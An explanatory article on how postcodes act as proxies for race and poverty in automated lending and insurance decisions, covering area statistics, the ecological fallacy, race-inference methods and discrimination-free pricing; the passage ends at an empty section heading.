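# Postcodes as proxies in automated decisions, and how the outcomes shape later judgments of trust

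## How does a postcode become an input to a decision?

A postcode is a short code that a postal service gives to a group of neighbouring addresses so that it can sort the mail. An insurer setting a premium, a bank considering a loan or a welfare office choosing which claims to check can also use a person's postcode to look up facts about the neighbourhood, such as how much crime it has, what its houses sell for and how many residents claim benefits. The organisation then treats those figures as a clue to the person. A change of address alone can change the price someone is quoted. University of Bristol researchers found this for Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) by collecting over 1,000 motor insurance quotes for one imaginary driver and changing only where she lived.

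A *postcode feature* is any model input derived from an address, whether the postcode itself or a statistic about the area. A *score* is a number that expresses how likely an outcome is, such as a missed payment, and a *threshold* is the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no. A *proxy* is a variable that carries information about another variable the model does not use directly. For example, a district's burglary rate is a proxy for the security of a particular house in it. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as ethnicity or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids or limits different treatment. Postcode is not a protected characteristic, but it correlates with race, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) points out. A *trust assessment* is any judgment of whether a person will pay, behave honestly or follow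 rules, made in order to grant or refuse something. Examples are a credit check and a landlord's decision about a prospective tenant.

When decisions sort people by place, two people with the same history get different treatment because their neighbours differ. A refusal, an arrest or a fraud flag then goes into a record, and another organisation later reads that record as a fact about the person, without seeing the postcode's role in it. The Centre, a UK government advisory body, gave an example from criminal justice. A criminal record depends partly on how likely the police are to arrest someone, so a model built to predict reoffending from such records may instead predict who gets caught.

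### What a postcode covers

A British postcode has four nested levels. In PO15 5RR, an example from the census data service Nomis, PO is the area, PO15 the district, PO15 5 the sector and the full code the unit. Ordnance Survey's *Glossary* gives 120 areas, roughly 3,000 districts and 11,200 sectors in Great Britain, and about 1.7 million units in the UK. A unit can contain between one and 100 addresses. The *Acorn Technical Guide* (2023) from CACI, a company that classifies neighbourhoods, puts the median residential postcode at 13 households and 31 residents. Only 1% of residential postcodes have more than 64 households.

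In the United States, the postal service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 and assigns them to delivery routes, so a ZIP code is strictly a list of delivery points and has no boundary. To map statistics by ZIP code, the Census Bureau has to create boundaries. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, it gives each inhabited census block the ZIP code that most of its addresses use, then joins the blocks that share a code. Population Review's *ZIP Code Tabulation Area (ZCTA)* reports approximately 33,000 of these areas, which works out at about 10,000 people each for a population of some 330 million. A study of "postcodes" in Britain and one of "ZIP codes" in America may therefore describe groups that differ in size by a factor of 300.

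A postcode with thirteen households is too small for most published statistics, partly because the figures would expose individuals. Analysts therefore match the postcode to a larger census area. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sets size limits for three levels of census area in England and Wales.

| Area | Households | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| UK residential postcode (median) | 13 | 31 |
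| Output area | 40–250 | 100–625 |
| Lower layer super output area (LSOA) | 400–1,200 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Middle layer super output area | 2,000–6,000 | 5,000–15,000 |
| US ZCTA (rough average) | n/a | 10,000 |

Matching a postcode to an area is simple and free. Every quarter ONS publishes a directory that links each UK postcode to the areas it falls in. ONS treats the postcode as a point on the map and finds the boundary that encloses it. If a postcode's addresses straddle a boundary, all of them go to the side that contains their average grid reference, so a few households get the statistics of the neighbouring area.

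### One address, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a lender that uses area data. The Centre's review describes how such a lender builds its model. Staff gather past applications and records of who borrowed and who repaid. A person decides which of these data the model may use, including whether it may use addresses. Software then looks for the combination of inputs that best predicts repayment.

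When the new application arrives, the system looks up her postcode to find its LSOA, then uses the LSOA's code to look up figures for the area in a table. If the neighbourhood ranks 5,000th of 33,755 in England for deprivation, where 1 is the most deprived, it falls in the second of ten equal bands. The system records the band as a number in her file, next to her income and repayment record.

In the simplest kind of model, each input gets a weight and the score is a sum:

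score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here *b* is a starting value, each *x* is an input and each *w* is the weight that the past data gave it. Our applicant starts with 500 points, gains 60 for her income and 70 for a clean repayment record, and loses 25 for her area. Her total is 605. The threshold is 620, so the lender refuses. An identical applicant in the ninth band, where the area adds 5 points, scores 635 and gets the loan. The area counted for far less than her own record did, and still it settled the matter, because she was near the line. (In a model made of decision trees no single weight exists, and the effect of the area can depend on everything else in the file.)

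An insurer usually sets a price rather than giving a yes or no. Its model estimates how much the insurer will pay out on the policy, which *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, calls the *expected claims cost*. The model commonly multiplies the factors together. If a driver's age, car and history point to £400 a year in claims and the area has a factor of 1.3, the estimate becomes £520, before the insurer adds expenses and profit.

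### Ways of turning a place into a number

Insurers sort postcodes into *rating territories*, or zones, each with its own loading on the premium. A model could instead estimate a separate effect for each of the 1.7 million postcodes, but those effects would be mostly noise because hardly any postcodes contain more than a handful of an insurer's customers. In *Geographical Spatial Analysis in Personal Lines Territorial Ratemaking*, Anderson (2003) identified this as the basic difficulty of pricing by area. UK motor and home insurers typically had around 20 zones at the time, and sometimes more than 100. A zone need not be one piece of land, so a street in Leeds can share a zone with a village in Kent if their claims are similar. Anderson also found that zoning varied considerably between insurers, so the same address could be in an expensive zone with one company and a cheap one with another.

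To decide which postcodes belong together, an insurer first fits a model without geography, using factors such as the driver's age or the type of building. It then looks at the residuals, which are the differences between predicted and actual claims. If the model's predictions are too low across a district and its neighbours, or too high across all of them, location is probably part of the reason. The insurer smooths the residuals across neighbouring areas, on the assumption that nearby places carry similar risk, then divides the smoothed values into groups and adds the groups to the model as a new factor. The Finnish actuary Talvensaari applied this method to home insurance data, including claims for accidental breakage. Towers Watson (2015), an actuarial consultancy, recommended a variant that begins with measured facts about the area, such as its crime rate and annual rainfall, and uses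 smoothing to capture what those facts don't explain. The advantage of this variant is that someone can name at least part of the reason for the price.

A blunter option is to replace the postcode with the area's average past outcome, for example the share of earlier borrowers there who defaulted. Small numbers cause trouble here too, and the usual cure is to pull the local rate towards the national one:

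adjusted rate = (n × local rate + k × national rate) ÷ (n + k)

where *n* is the number of past cases in the area and *k* sets how much local evidence it takes to override the national figure. Take 40 past borrowers with a default rate of 10%, a national rate of 4% and *k* at 100. The area enters the model at 5.7%. Of all the encodings this one leans most directly on the neighbours, since the input is nothing but their record.

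Others use an existing official index. The government's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) rank every LSOA in England on seven subjects and combine them, weighting income and employment at 22.5% each, education and health at 13.5% each, and crime, housing and the living environment at 9.3% each. Anyone can download a file that lists every postcode in England with its LSOA and ranks. Each rank describes an area of about 1,500 people and is relative, so an area can move up the ranking because other places got worse.

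Other inputs are distances, such as how far a house stands from a river, which a home insurer might measure. Some inputs describe the area within a set distance of the address, such as the number of people who live within two kilometres. Ready-made neighbourhood types combine dozens of such figures into one label.

### How Acorn and Mosaic are built and sold

A *geodemographic classification* sorts small areas or households into types that are supposed to share a way of life. *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Charles Booth's poverty map of Victorian London. The American sociologist Jonathan Robbin created the first computer version, PRIZM, with money from a federal housing department that wanted to direct grants to cities with a history of rioting. In Britain, Richard Webber classified neighbourhoods for a partly state-funded think tank, then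 joined CACI in 1979, where his system became Acorn. He later founded the division of the credit reference company Experian that produced Mosaic, which was commercial from the start. Acorn and Mosaic are both still on sale.

CACI's Acorn classification assigns each UK postcode to one of 65 types, which form 22 groups and seven categories. CACI starts with data on single addresses, such as Land Registry sale prices, energy certificates, lists of social housing and rental adverts. It combines these by postcode, then adds census data and the results of its own models of income and house prices. This gives about forty characteristics for every postcode, including qualifications, tenure, the share of residents on Universal Credit (the main UK working-age benefit), and local house prices compared with those in the surrounding ten kilometres. Four of the characteristics are the South Asian, Chinese,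 Black African and Black Caribbean shares of the population. An organisation that never records ethnicity can therefore buy a classification that is partly based on it.

CACI then groups similar postcodes into types. It treats each postcode as a point in a space with one dimension per characteristic, so that similar postcodes lie close together. With forty dimensions, the distances between points become much the same, which makes clusters hard to find. CACI therefore uses a deep learning model to map the points into fewer dimensions, then runs a standard clustering method on the result. Dense clusters become types. Staff assign a few places by hand, including prisons and some student halls. Where a few new houses are built in an old street, CACI provisionally assumes that they resemble the houses around them.

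CACI tests the result by checking how well the types separate people in market research surveys by characteristics such as occupation and lifestyle attitudes. That test is sensible for a marketing product, but it gives no direct evidence that the types predict who will repay a loan or tell the truth on a benefit claim. A buyer who wants to use them for either purpose has to test that separately.

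The UK House Price Index is a documented case of a model that uses Acorn. According to the government's quality note, *Acorn consumer classification (CACI)*, statisticians match each sale to an Acorn group by postcode and enter the group in a regression with five other variables. Only floor area and property type generally explain more of the price. The matching was much less complete for new homes. In a test on 2016 data, statisticians could match 99% of existing homes but only 40% of new ones. A wrong label does little harm here because the index values buildings, but the same matching by postcode works just as well on a file of loan applicants.

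Mosaic can classify individual households. Its eighth release has 18 groups and 68 types, and 74% of its inputs are now at household level, according to Experian's *What is Mosaic?*. Its sources include census tables, property records and Experian's marketing database, which draws on credit bureau data. Experian's *Pricing Document* (2026) for public bodies lists prices for the labels from £4,935 a year for up to 25,000 records at postcode level to £101,475 for more than 22 million at person level.

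Experian presents Mosaic as a tool for marketing and for planning services, though an English police force once used it in custody decisions. On a page for the public, Experian says of its predictions that "some things will be right, and some will not", and that its clients, not Experian, make the decisions. A client may therefore make a decision knowing little more than the label, while Experian, which knows how the label was produced, takes no part.

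### Redlining

Lenders graded neighbourhoods long before postcodes existed. In the United States, refusing mortgages by neighbourhood is called *redlining*, a term associated with maps made by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that took over the loans of struggling home owners during the Depression. By 1936 HOLC had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021). In the late 1930s it produced colour-coded maps of American cities that summarised lending risk by area. Red marked the worst grade, which Black neighbourhoods overwhelmingly received.

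Economic historians have undermined much of the familiar account that these maps cut Black neighbourhoods off from credit. In *The HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues calculated that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. Most of those households already lived in distressed areas, so a map based on economic conditions alone would still have put most of them in low-rated zones. But the maps were not harmless. According to NBER's summary of the research, they locked in existing patterns of segregation, although they did not create them.

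The federal government was still at fault. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that HOLC lent widely in Black neighbourhoods and that the exclusion came from the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages against default. From the start, before the HOLC maps existed, the agency declined to insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived, and its practice changed little once the maps were made. Its staff graded neighbourhoods by their own method, using block-by-block figures from the census and from New Deal relief programmes.

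## How much does a postcode say about the person who lives there?

A postcode can improve a model's predictions on average and still be weak evidence about any one applicant. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan from area X, where 10% of borrowers default, and another 1,000 from area Y, where 4% do. A lender that accepts everyone gets 140 defaults on 2,000 loans, a rate of 7%. If it refuses everyone from X, its default rate falls to 4%, but 900 of the 1,000 people it refuses would have repaid.

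Refusing applicants from area X may still be profitable. If the lender earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £1,000 on each default, area X brings in £90,000 and costs £100,000, while area Y makes a profit of £56,000. Lending in X loses money even though a typical applicant there has a 90% chance of repaying, compared with 96% in Y.

The variation in outcomes has two parts, one between areas and one within them. Across all 2,000 borrowers, the variance is 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.0651. Each area's rate lies 0.03 from the average, so the variance between areas is 0.03², or 0.0009. The difference between the areas therefore accounts for 1.4% of the variation, and the other 98.6% is between people who live in the same area.

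### The ecological fallacy

The *ecological fallacy* is the error of inferring something about an individual from the average of their group or area. If 10% of borrowers in X default and a lender knows only an applicant's address, it can reasonably give her a 10% chance of default. It is an error to conclude from this that she is an unreliable borrower, or to keep using the 10% after learning more about her.

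Suppose that in both areas, 2.5% of borrowers with a clean repayment record default, as do 40% of those who have missed payments before. X has 800 applicants with clean records and 200 without, while Y has 960 and 40. This produces the 100 defaults in X and 40 in Y from the example, so the whole gap comes from the mix of people in each area. An applicant with a clean record is equally likely to default in either area, so a lender that has seen her record learns nothing more about her risk from her postcode. In real data, some difference between areas may remain among borrowers with similar records. That difference is what the postcode adds to the model, and it can be far smaller than the raw gap.

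The same caution applies to links between two characteristics. As *A comparison of methods for calculating general practice level socioeconomic deprivation* explains, an association between deprivation and deaths across areas may not hold for the individuals in them. Similarly, if districts with more students have more burglary claims, the students may not be the ones claiming, because burglars may prefer the larger houses nearby.

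### How mixed real neighbourhoods are

In the most income-deprived tenth of English neighbourhoods, 56.2% of residents are income deprived, meaning broadly that they depend on means-tested benefits and have low incomes, against 4.6% in the least deprived tenth (Noble, McLennan and colleagues, 2025, *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025*). Even so, anyone who assumed that a resident of the most deprived tenth was income deprived would be wrong 44% of the time. The government's guidance on the *English indices of deprivation 2025* warns that the overall index is "not a suitable tool for targeting individuals". The index is also weaker at telling less deprived areas apart, so it was not built for a model that treats the step from the eighth band to the ninth like the step from the first to the second.

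Jerrim's *Measuring Disadvantage* (2021) compared several area measures with the family incomes of 7,439 children in England, which parents had reported six times between infancy and age 14. Of the area measures, Acorn, the commercial classification of postcodes, had the strongest correlation with income, at 0.56, compared with 0.47 for the Index of Multiple Deprivation. Jerrim counted the poorest fifth of children as low-income. At its best cut-off, Acorn missed 24% of these children and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. Out of 1,000 children, it would flag 152 of the 200 from low-income families and 248 of the other 800, so most of the flagged children would not be from low-income families.

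A measure based on the child's own family, the share of school years in which the child qualified for free school meals, did better. It missed a similar proportion of low-income children (26%) but wrongly flagged only 20% of the rest. The deprivation index also systematically understated the chance of low income among ethnic minority children, renters and single-parent families.

Universities use area measures to decide who gets a lower entry offer, so a wrongly flagged applicant benefits. *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access* (2022) argues that these measures wrongly flag too many people even for that purpose, because places and money then go to people who don't need them. When a lender or a fraud team makes the same mistake, it harms the person wrongly flagged.

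Bryere, Pornet and colleagues found a similar pattern in France in *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices* (2017). They compared area scores from the seven indices with the circumstances of 9,598 people who had attended health examinations. They counted a person as deprived if at least two of four things applied: no diploma, no job, money troubles or state health cover for people on low incomes. They then measured how well each index separated deprived people from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best indices scored about 0.72 and the worst 0.53.

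The Townsend index, one of the best area deprivation indices, placed 51% of deprived people in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 20% of everyone else. Deprived people were a minority of the sample, so they made up only about 23% of those living in that fifth. The sample included about three times the national share of people with low-income health cover, so the deprived share would probably have been lower in a more representative sample.

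### Redrawing the boundary

An area's average also depends on where someone drew its boundary, which geographers call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Suppose area X lies west of area Y, and each has a northern and a southern block of 500 borrowers. X has 60 defaults in its northern block and 40 in its southern block, while Y has 10 in the north and 30 in the south. A lender that refuses applicants from any area with a default rate above 9% would refuse those from X, where the rate is 10%, but not those from Y, where it is 4%. If the boundary instead separated the two northern blocks from the two southern ones, both areas would have a rate of 7%, and the lender would not refuse applicants from either.

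| How the map divides the blocks | Default rates | Applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| West and east (X and Y) | 10% and 4% | 1,000 |
| North and south | 7% and 7% | 0 |
| Four separate blocks | 12%, 8%, 2% and 6% | 500 |
| One area | 7% | 0 |

An applicant in the southwest block is refused a loan under the first map but gets one under the other three, even though everyone behaves the same way in every row.

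People in smaller areas are usually more alike, but even a small area can be a poor guide to the individuals who live there. In *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis*, researchers in Slovenia tested one deprivation index at five scales, from the areas around polling stations to whole regions. The index did not separate deprived from affluent individuals well at any scale. Figures for small areas are also noisier, which is one reason insurers group postcodes into zones.

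### Place as a cause and as a marker

Sometimes the place itself creates the risk. A car parked on a street with many thefts is more likely to be stolen whoever owns it, and a house beside a river can flood however careful its occupants are. In other cases the address only correlates with risk, because people with certain incomes or histories tend to live there. A useful test is whether the risk would follow the person to a new address, as a habit of missing payments would but a flood risk would not.

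The English index combines information about residents, such as benefit claims and qualifications, with information about their surroundings, such as air quality, noise and road accidents. In Kensington and Chelsea, one of London's richest boroughs, 73% of neighbourhoods are in the most deprived tenth for living environment. The index's crime measure estimates the risk of becoming a victim. A high burglary rate may matter to a home insurer, but it is not evidence that the residents are burglars, and an organisation that used it to judge their honesty would penalise them for harm done to them.

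Neighbourhoods can also change the people who grow up in them. The strongest evidence comes from Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that the US housing department began in 1994 with 4,604 families in high-poverty public housing in five cities. Families who leave a poor area usually differ from those who stay, which makes ordinary comparisons unreliable, so the department assigned families to three groups by lottery. One group received a rent voucher that could be used only in areas with a poverty rate below 10% for the first year. A second group received an ordinary voucher, and a control group received none. Early follow-ups found that adults were healthier and families were safer, but found no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older children.

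In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records to follow up the younger children once they had grown up. In their mid-twenties, children who were under 13 when their families won the restricted voucher had incomes $1,624 a year higher than the control group's. Only 48% of those families used the voucher, and the estimated gain for children who moved with it was $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average income. Winning the voucher also raised college attendance from 16.5% to 19%.

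For children aged 13 to 18, the estimated effects were slightly negative, though mostly not statistically significant. Adults who moved lost an estimated $734 a year, and the top of the margin of error was a gain of only 12%. Chetty and colleagues suggest that each childhood year in a better area helps, but the move itself disrupts a child's friendships, so only those who move early benefit overall. The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because the children who moved youngest also spent longest in the new area.

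The economists had a reason to split the results by age after earlier studies had found no effect on earnings. Research on more than five million families who moved had shown larger gains for younger children. Splitting results this way can produce a pattern by chance, but the result also held in a test that accounted for the many subgroups researchers had already examined.

If this explanation is right, an adult's earnings depend more on the neighbourhood where she grew up than on the one where she lives now, but a lender looks up her current one. Someone who left a poor district at 20 gets the score of her new street, while someone who moved into that district last month gets the district's low score. The experiment measured incomes and education, so it provides no evidence that living in a poor area makes an adult less honest or less willing to repay.

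### How well an address reveals ethnicity

In a ZIP code where 95% of residents are White, a guess that a resident is White will be right 95% of the time. In an evenly mixed one the address hardly helps. US auditors therefore combine it with the person's name. They need to guess because US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race, except for mortgages, which makes it hard to check whether they treat racial groups differently. (The FCA's research on motor insurance works with the ethnic mix of local areas instead.)

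The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname, then uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to take account of the address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. A person with that surname lives in an area that contains 0.05% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Multiplying the surname and area shares for each group gives 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for Black and 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White, so the probability that the person is Black is 0.0002 ÷ 0.00026, or 77%. If the two area shares were swapped,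 the probability would fall to 12%. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by P(first name | race).

Both methods assume that, within a racial group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. That assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. According to *STRATA* (2025), which presents an alternative model, researchers often report overall accuracy for BISG in the low-to-mid 80% range.

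### What the errors do to a fairness audit

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) tested BIFSG, which estimates race from first name, surname and ZIP code, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Its best guess was right for 81% of them, compared with 67% if everyone had been labelled White. It correctly identified 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters, and labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters White. Because BIFSG also uses names, an address alone would usually reveal less.

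Xin and colleagues then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on the race voters had reported, Black drivers' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than White drivers'. The researchers first calculated how mislabelling alone would change that gap if everyone had the average premium of their true group. About 22% of the people whom the method labelled Black were White, which would lower that group's average to $2.08 above the true White average. The group labelled White includes the 140,072 Black voters, which would raise its average by $0.37 and shrink the measured gap to $1.71.

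When they used the actual premiums, however, the estimated gap grew to $3.42, which is 29% too large. The method tends to assign people to the most common group in their area. It is therefore more likely to mislabel Black drivers as White in mostly White ZIP codes, where premiums tend to be lower, and White drivers as Black in mostly Black ones, where premiums tend to be higher. Both errors tend to widen the estimated gap. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black drivers was still 31% too large. The method underestimated the raw gaps for Hispanic and Asian drivers.

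The researchers used quotes for one standard driver with a clean record, so these premiums depended only on ZIP code, age and sex. That makes the outcome unusually sensitive to errors linked to place, and the error in an audit of real prices might be larger or smaller. But according to *STRATA*, Greenwald and colleagues also found in 2024 that errors in guessing race biased the measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%.

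Colorado's insurance regulator proposed in 2023 that life insurers use BIFSG to test their own decisions every year. With errors like these, an insurer could fail the test because the method overestimates a small gap, or pass because it underestimates a large one. Xin and colleagues recommend using the results to decide where to investigate further, rather than as a final measure of discrimination.

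## When is a postcode a stand-in for race or poverty?

An address can indicate a person's ethnicity, but a model that uses addresses does not necessarily discriminate. A home insurer might charge more in a mostly Black district because the river floods there. Or it might charge more because Black customers claimed more in its past data and postcode is the model's closest substitute for race. *Proxy discrimination* means treating people differently through a variable that is useful wholly or partly because it stands in for a protected characteristic. This definition covers the second case but not the first. Other definitions classify the cases differently. Tschantz (2022) compared the definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and concluded that no single one is clearly right.

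### Correlation, usefulness and use

The loosest definition of a proxy counts any variable that correlates with a protected trait. Postcode meets this definition, but so does nearly every other variable. Tschantz gives the example of a test for the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a model using it to predict the disease was using it as a stand-in for race. Correlation also depends on the population. A variable might track race closely in Atlanta but not across Georgia as a whole, so an auditor could find a proxy in one and not the other.

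*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a type of *disparate impact*, the US term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. To qualify, the practice must be useful to the organisation at least partly because it has that effect. Redlining is the paper's standard example of intentional proxy discrimination, since refusing to serve Black districts let firms exclude Black customers covertly. It can also happen unintentionally. If a trait predicts claims and the insurer withholds it from the model, software that searches for accurate predictors will tend to find substitutes.

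They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for Black Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have these cancers in the family. If the insurer added genetic risk to the model, membership would probably no longer help predict claims, but if it added race instead, membership would probably predict them just as well as before. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk but not for race, even if the higher price falls mostly on Black customers.

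Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search a model's calculation for any step that is closely associated with a trait such as race and also affects the outcome. The step and the trait must each predict the other. In their examples, a bank serves two mostly white ZIP codes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends only in the mostly white ZIP codes, it is using them in place of race. If it lends in one ZIP code of each kind, it still uses information that could reveal race, but Datta and colleagues find no proxy use because the bank's rule doesn't separate applicants by race.

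In the most devious version, the bank sorts applicants by the racial make-up of their ZIP code, then hides this by making offers to people who will probably decline. Suppose it makes offers to the keen half of applicants in white areas and the reluctant half in Black areas. Half of each group gets an offer, so the bank would look fair if judged by offer rates, even though it turns away every keen applicant from the Black areas.

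An auditor needs the model's code to detect proxy use reliably. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use that ignores how the program is written can meet four reasonable requirements at once. One requirement is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of it should not change the verdict. People must still judge whether each proxy use their method finds is acceptable.

### One case, different verdicts

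Suppose half the homes in a town are on a flood plain. Black residents occupy 90% of those homes and 10% of the others, and flood damage is the only reason claims differ. An insurer charges more to insure homes on the flood plain.

The flood plain is a proxy for race under the correlation definition but not under Prince and Schwarcz's, because adding race to the model would leave the flood charge unchanged. Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 to 1, and the flood plain and race score 0.36. Whether the model has proxy use therefore depends on the threshold the auditor chooses, and someone must then decide whether the flood risk justifies that use.

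Tschantz breaks the definitions of proxy discrimination into seven elements. The more of them that hold, and the more strongly, the better the case for calling something proxy discrimination.

| Element | Meaning for a postcode and race | Flood plain |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The postcode can predict race | Yes |
| Proxy use | The postcode affects the model's output | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself | Yes |
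| Bottom-line impact | Outcomes differ by race | Yes |
| Consequential use | Using the postcode causes that difference | Yes |
| Substitution | The model uses the postcode because it does not use race | No |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the postcode because it can predict race | No |

Black residents do pay more in this town, which may be a good reason to act. Flood defences would help them, but removing the effect of race from the price would not.

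### Testing for a proxy

Real postcodes often carry both kinds of information. One way to separate them is to add the protected trait to the model and see how much the suspected proxy still contributes. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they have. Each variable accounts for half of the differences in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status, which the bank may not use to refuse a loan, both contributions fall to zero, because the variables had predicted default only by indicating who was divorced.

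*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats a shift of this kind as direct evidence of a proxy. Showing that a postcode can predict race is weaker evidence, because it establishes only that proxy discrimination is possible. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) applies the same caution to insurers that feed their models numerical summaries from larger, pretrained models. These summaries may make protected traits easier to infer, but evidence of a proxy has to come from how the final pricing model uses them.

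The test can mislead, however. If two variables predict claims equally well, some statistical methods split the weight between them, so each variable's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 when the other is added to the model. As Tschantz points out, each would then look like a proxy for the other.

### How a postcode absorbs the effect of race

Leaving a trait out of a model does not remove its effect. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, show why with a formula. Let *x* be the information that the insurer may use, here just the area, and *d* the protected trait. The expected claims cost of someone with both is m(x, d). A model that never sees *d* arrives at this price:

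ordinary price(x) = sum over d of m(x, d) × P(d | x)

P(d | x) is the share of customers in area *x* who have trait *d*. Nobody has to know that share, because the area's average claims already reflect it.

Suppose each member of group D costs £500 a year in claims and each other customer costs £400. Living in area X adds £60 to any customer's yearly claims. Areas X and Y have equal numbers of customers, and group D makes up 80% of those in X and 20% of those in Y.

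Ordinary price in X = 0.8 × £560 + 0.2 × £460 = £540

Ordinary price in Y = 0.2 × £500 + 0.8 × £400 = £420

The gap is £120, but the place itself accounts for only £60. The other £60 comes from who lives there. Lindholm and colleagues remove that part by replacing P(d | x) with a weight P*(d) that is the same in every area:

corrected price(x) = sum over d of m(x, d) × P*(d)

A natural choice for the weight is the group's share of all customers, which is 50% here.

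Corrected price in X = 0.5 × £560 + 0.5 × £460 = £510

Corrected price in Y = 0.5 × £500 + 0.5 × £400 = £450

The gap is now £60, and the insurer collects the same total as before.

| Customer | Share of customers | Expected cost | Ordinary price | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group D, area X | 40% | £560 | £540 | £510 |
| Others, area X | 10% | £460 | £540 | £510 |
| Group D, area Y | 10% | £500 | £420 | £450 |
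| Others, area Y | 40% | £400 | £420 | £450 |

Under ordinary pricing, someone outside group D who lives in X pays £80 more than her expected cost, mostly because many of her neighbours are in group D. The correction spreads the group's extra cost evenly, so everyone outside the group pays £50 more than their expected cost and everyone in it pays £50 less, wherever they live.

The totals match because the area adds the same amount for both groups; otherwise they can differ. In an invented health insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, women claim more than men and make up 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers. The correction lowers the predicted claims per smoker from 0.229 to 0.200, but the corrected prices cover only 110.8 of the 112 claims. Raising the weight for women from 44.8%, their share of the customers, to 48.3% closes the shortfall.

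Corrected prices can still differ between groups. In the postcode example, members of group D pay £72 more than others on average under ordinary pricing and £36 more after the correction, because more of them live in X. Equal prices across groups, or *demographic parity*, is a different goal. Many methods that achieve it set prices partly by group, which is direct discrimination, as The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* explains. The correction also doesn't account for why X is more expensive. If the extra £60 reflects decades of neglected roads, residents still pay it. Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not try to correct for past or present injustice.

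### The Bayes Business School measure

In 2026 the same team published a way to measure how much proxy discrimination a set of prices contains. One of the four researchers, Andreas Tsanakas, works at Bayes Business School in London. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, compare the actual prices with the closest prices that are free of proxy discrimination:

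PD = smallest possible average of [price(x) − c − sum over d of v(d) × m(x, d)]² ÷ variance of the prices

Here *c* is a flat amount and the *v*(d) are weights. Neither *c* nor the weights vary from customer to customer, and the weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. PD runs from 0, when prices are free of proxy discrimination, to 1. In the postcode example, the closest acceptable prices are £510 and £450, each £30 from the actual price. The actual prices are each £60 from their average, so PD is 30² ÷ 60², or 0.25.

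The researchers tested the measure on motor insurance records from a large multinational, covering 165,511 years of driving from around 2000. The company had recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it for pricing. The researchers built a pricing model without ethnicity, and its PD was 0.00277. This figure is small partly because the measure squares the differences. Its square root is 0.053, so the typical distortion was about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. The researchers judged the PD to be substantial after comparing it with the effect of deliberate distortions to the model.

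The distortion was also concentrated on certain people, most of all drivers aged around 20 in one ethnic group. Members of that group made about 36 claims per 100 years of cover, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups. A customer in this group could therefore face a noticeable effect that the overall figure did not show.

The method also estimates how much each input contributes to proxy discrimination. One input stood out, while a few reduced the discrimination. For commercial reasons the researchers disguised the name of every input except age, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the one that stood out was postcode. In the university's announcement, Mahony mentions postcode as a general example of a proxy for ethnicity, not as a finding from the data. Tsanakas suggests that auditors and regulators could use the measure too. They would not need to see inside an insurer's model,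 but they would need data on ethnicity to estimate what each ethnic group costs to insure.

### Objections to correcting prices

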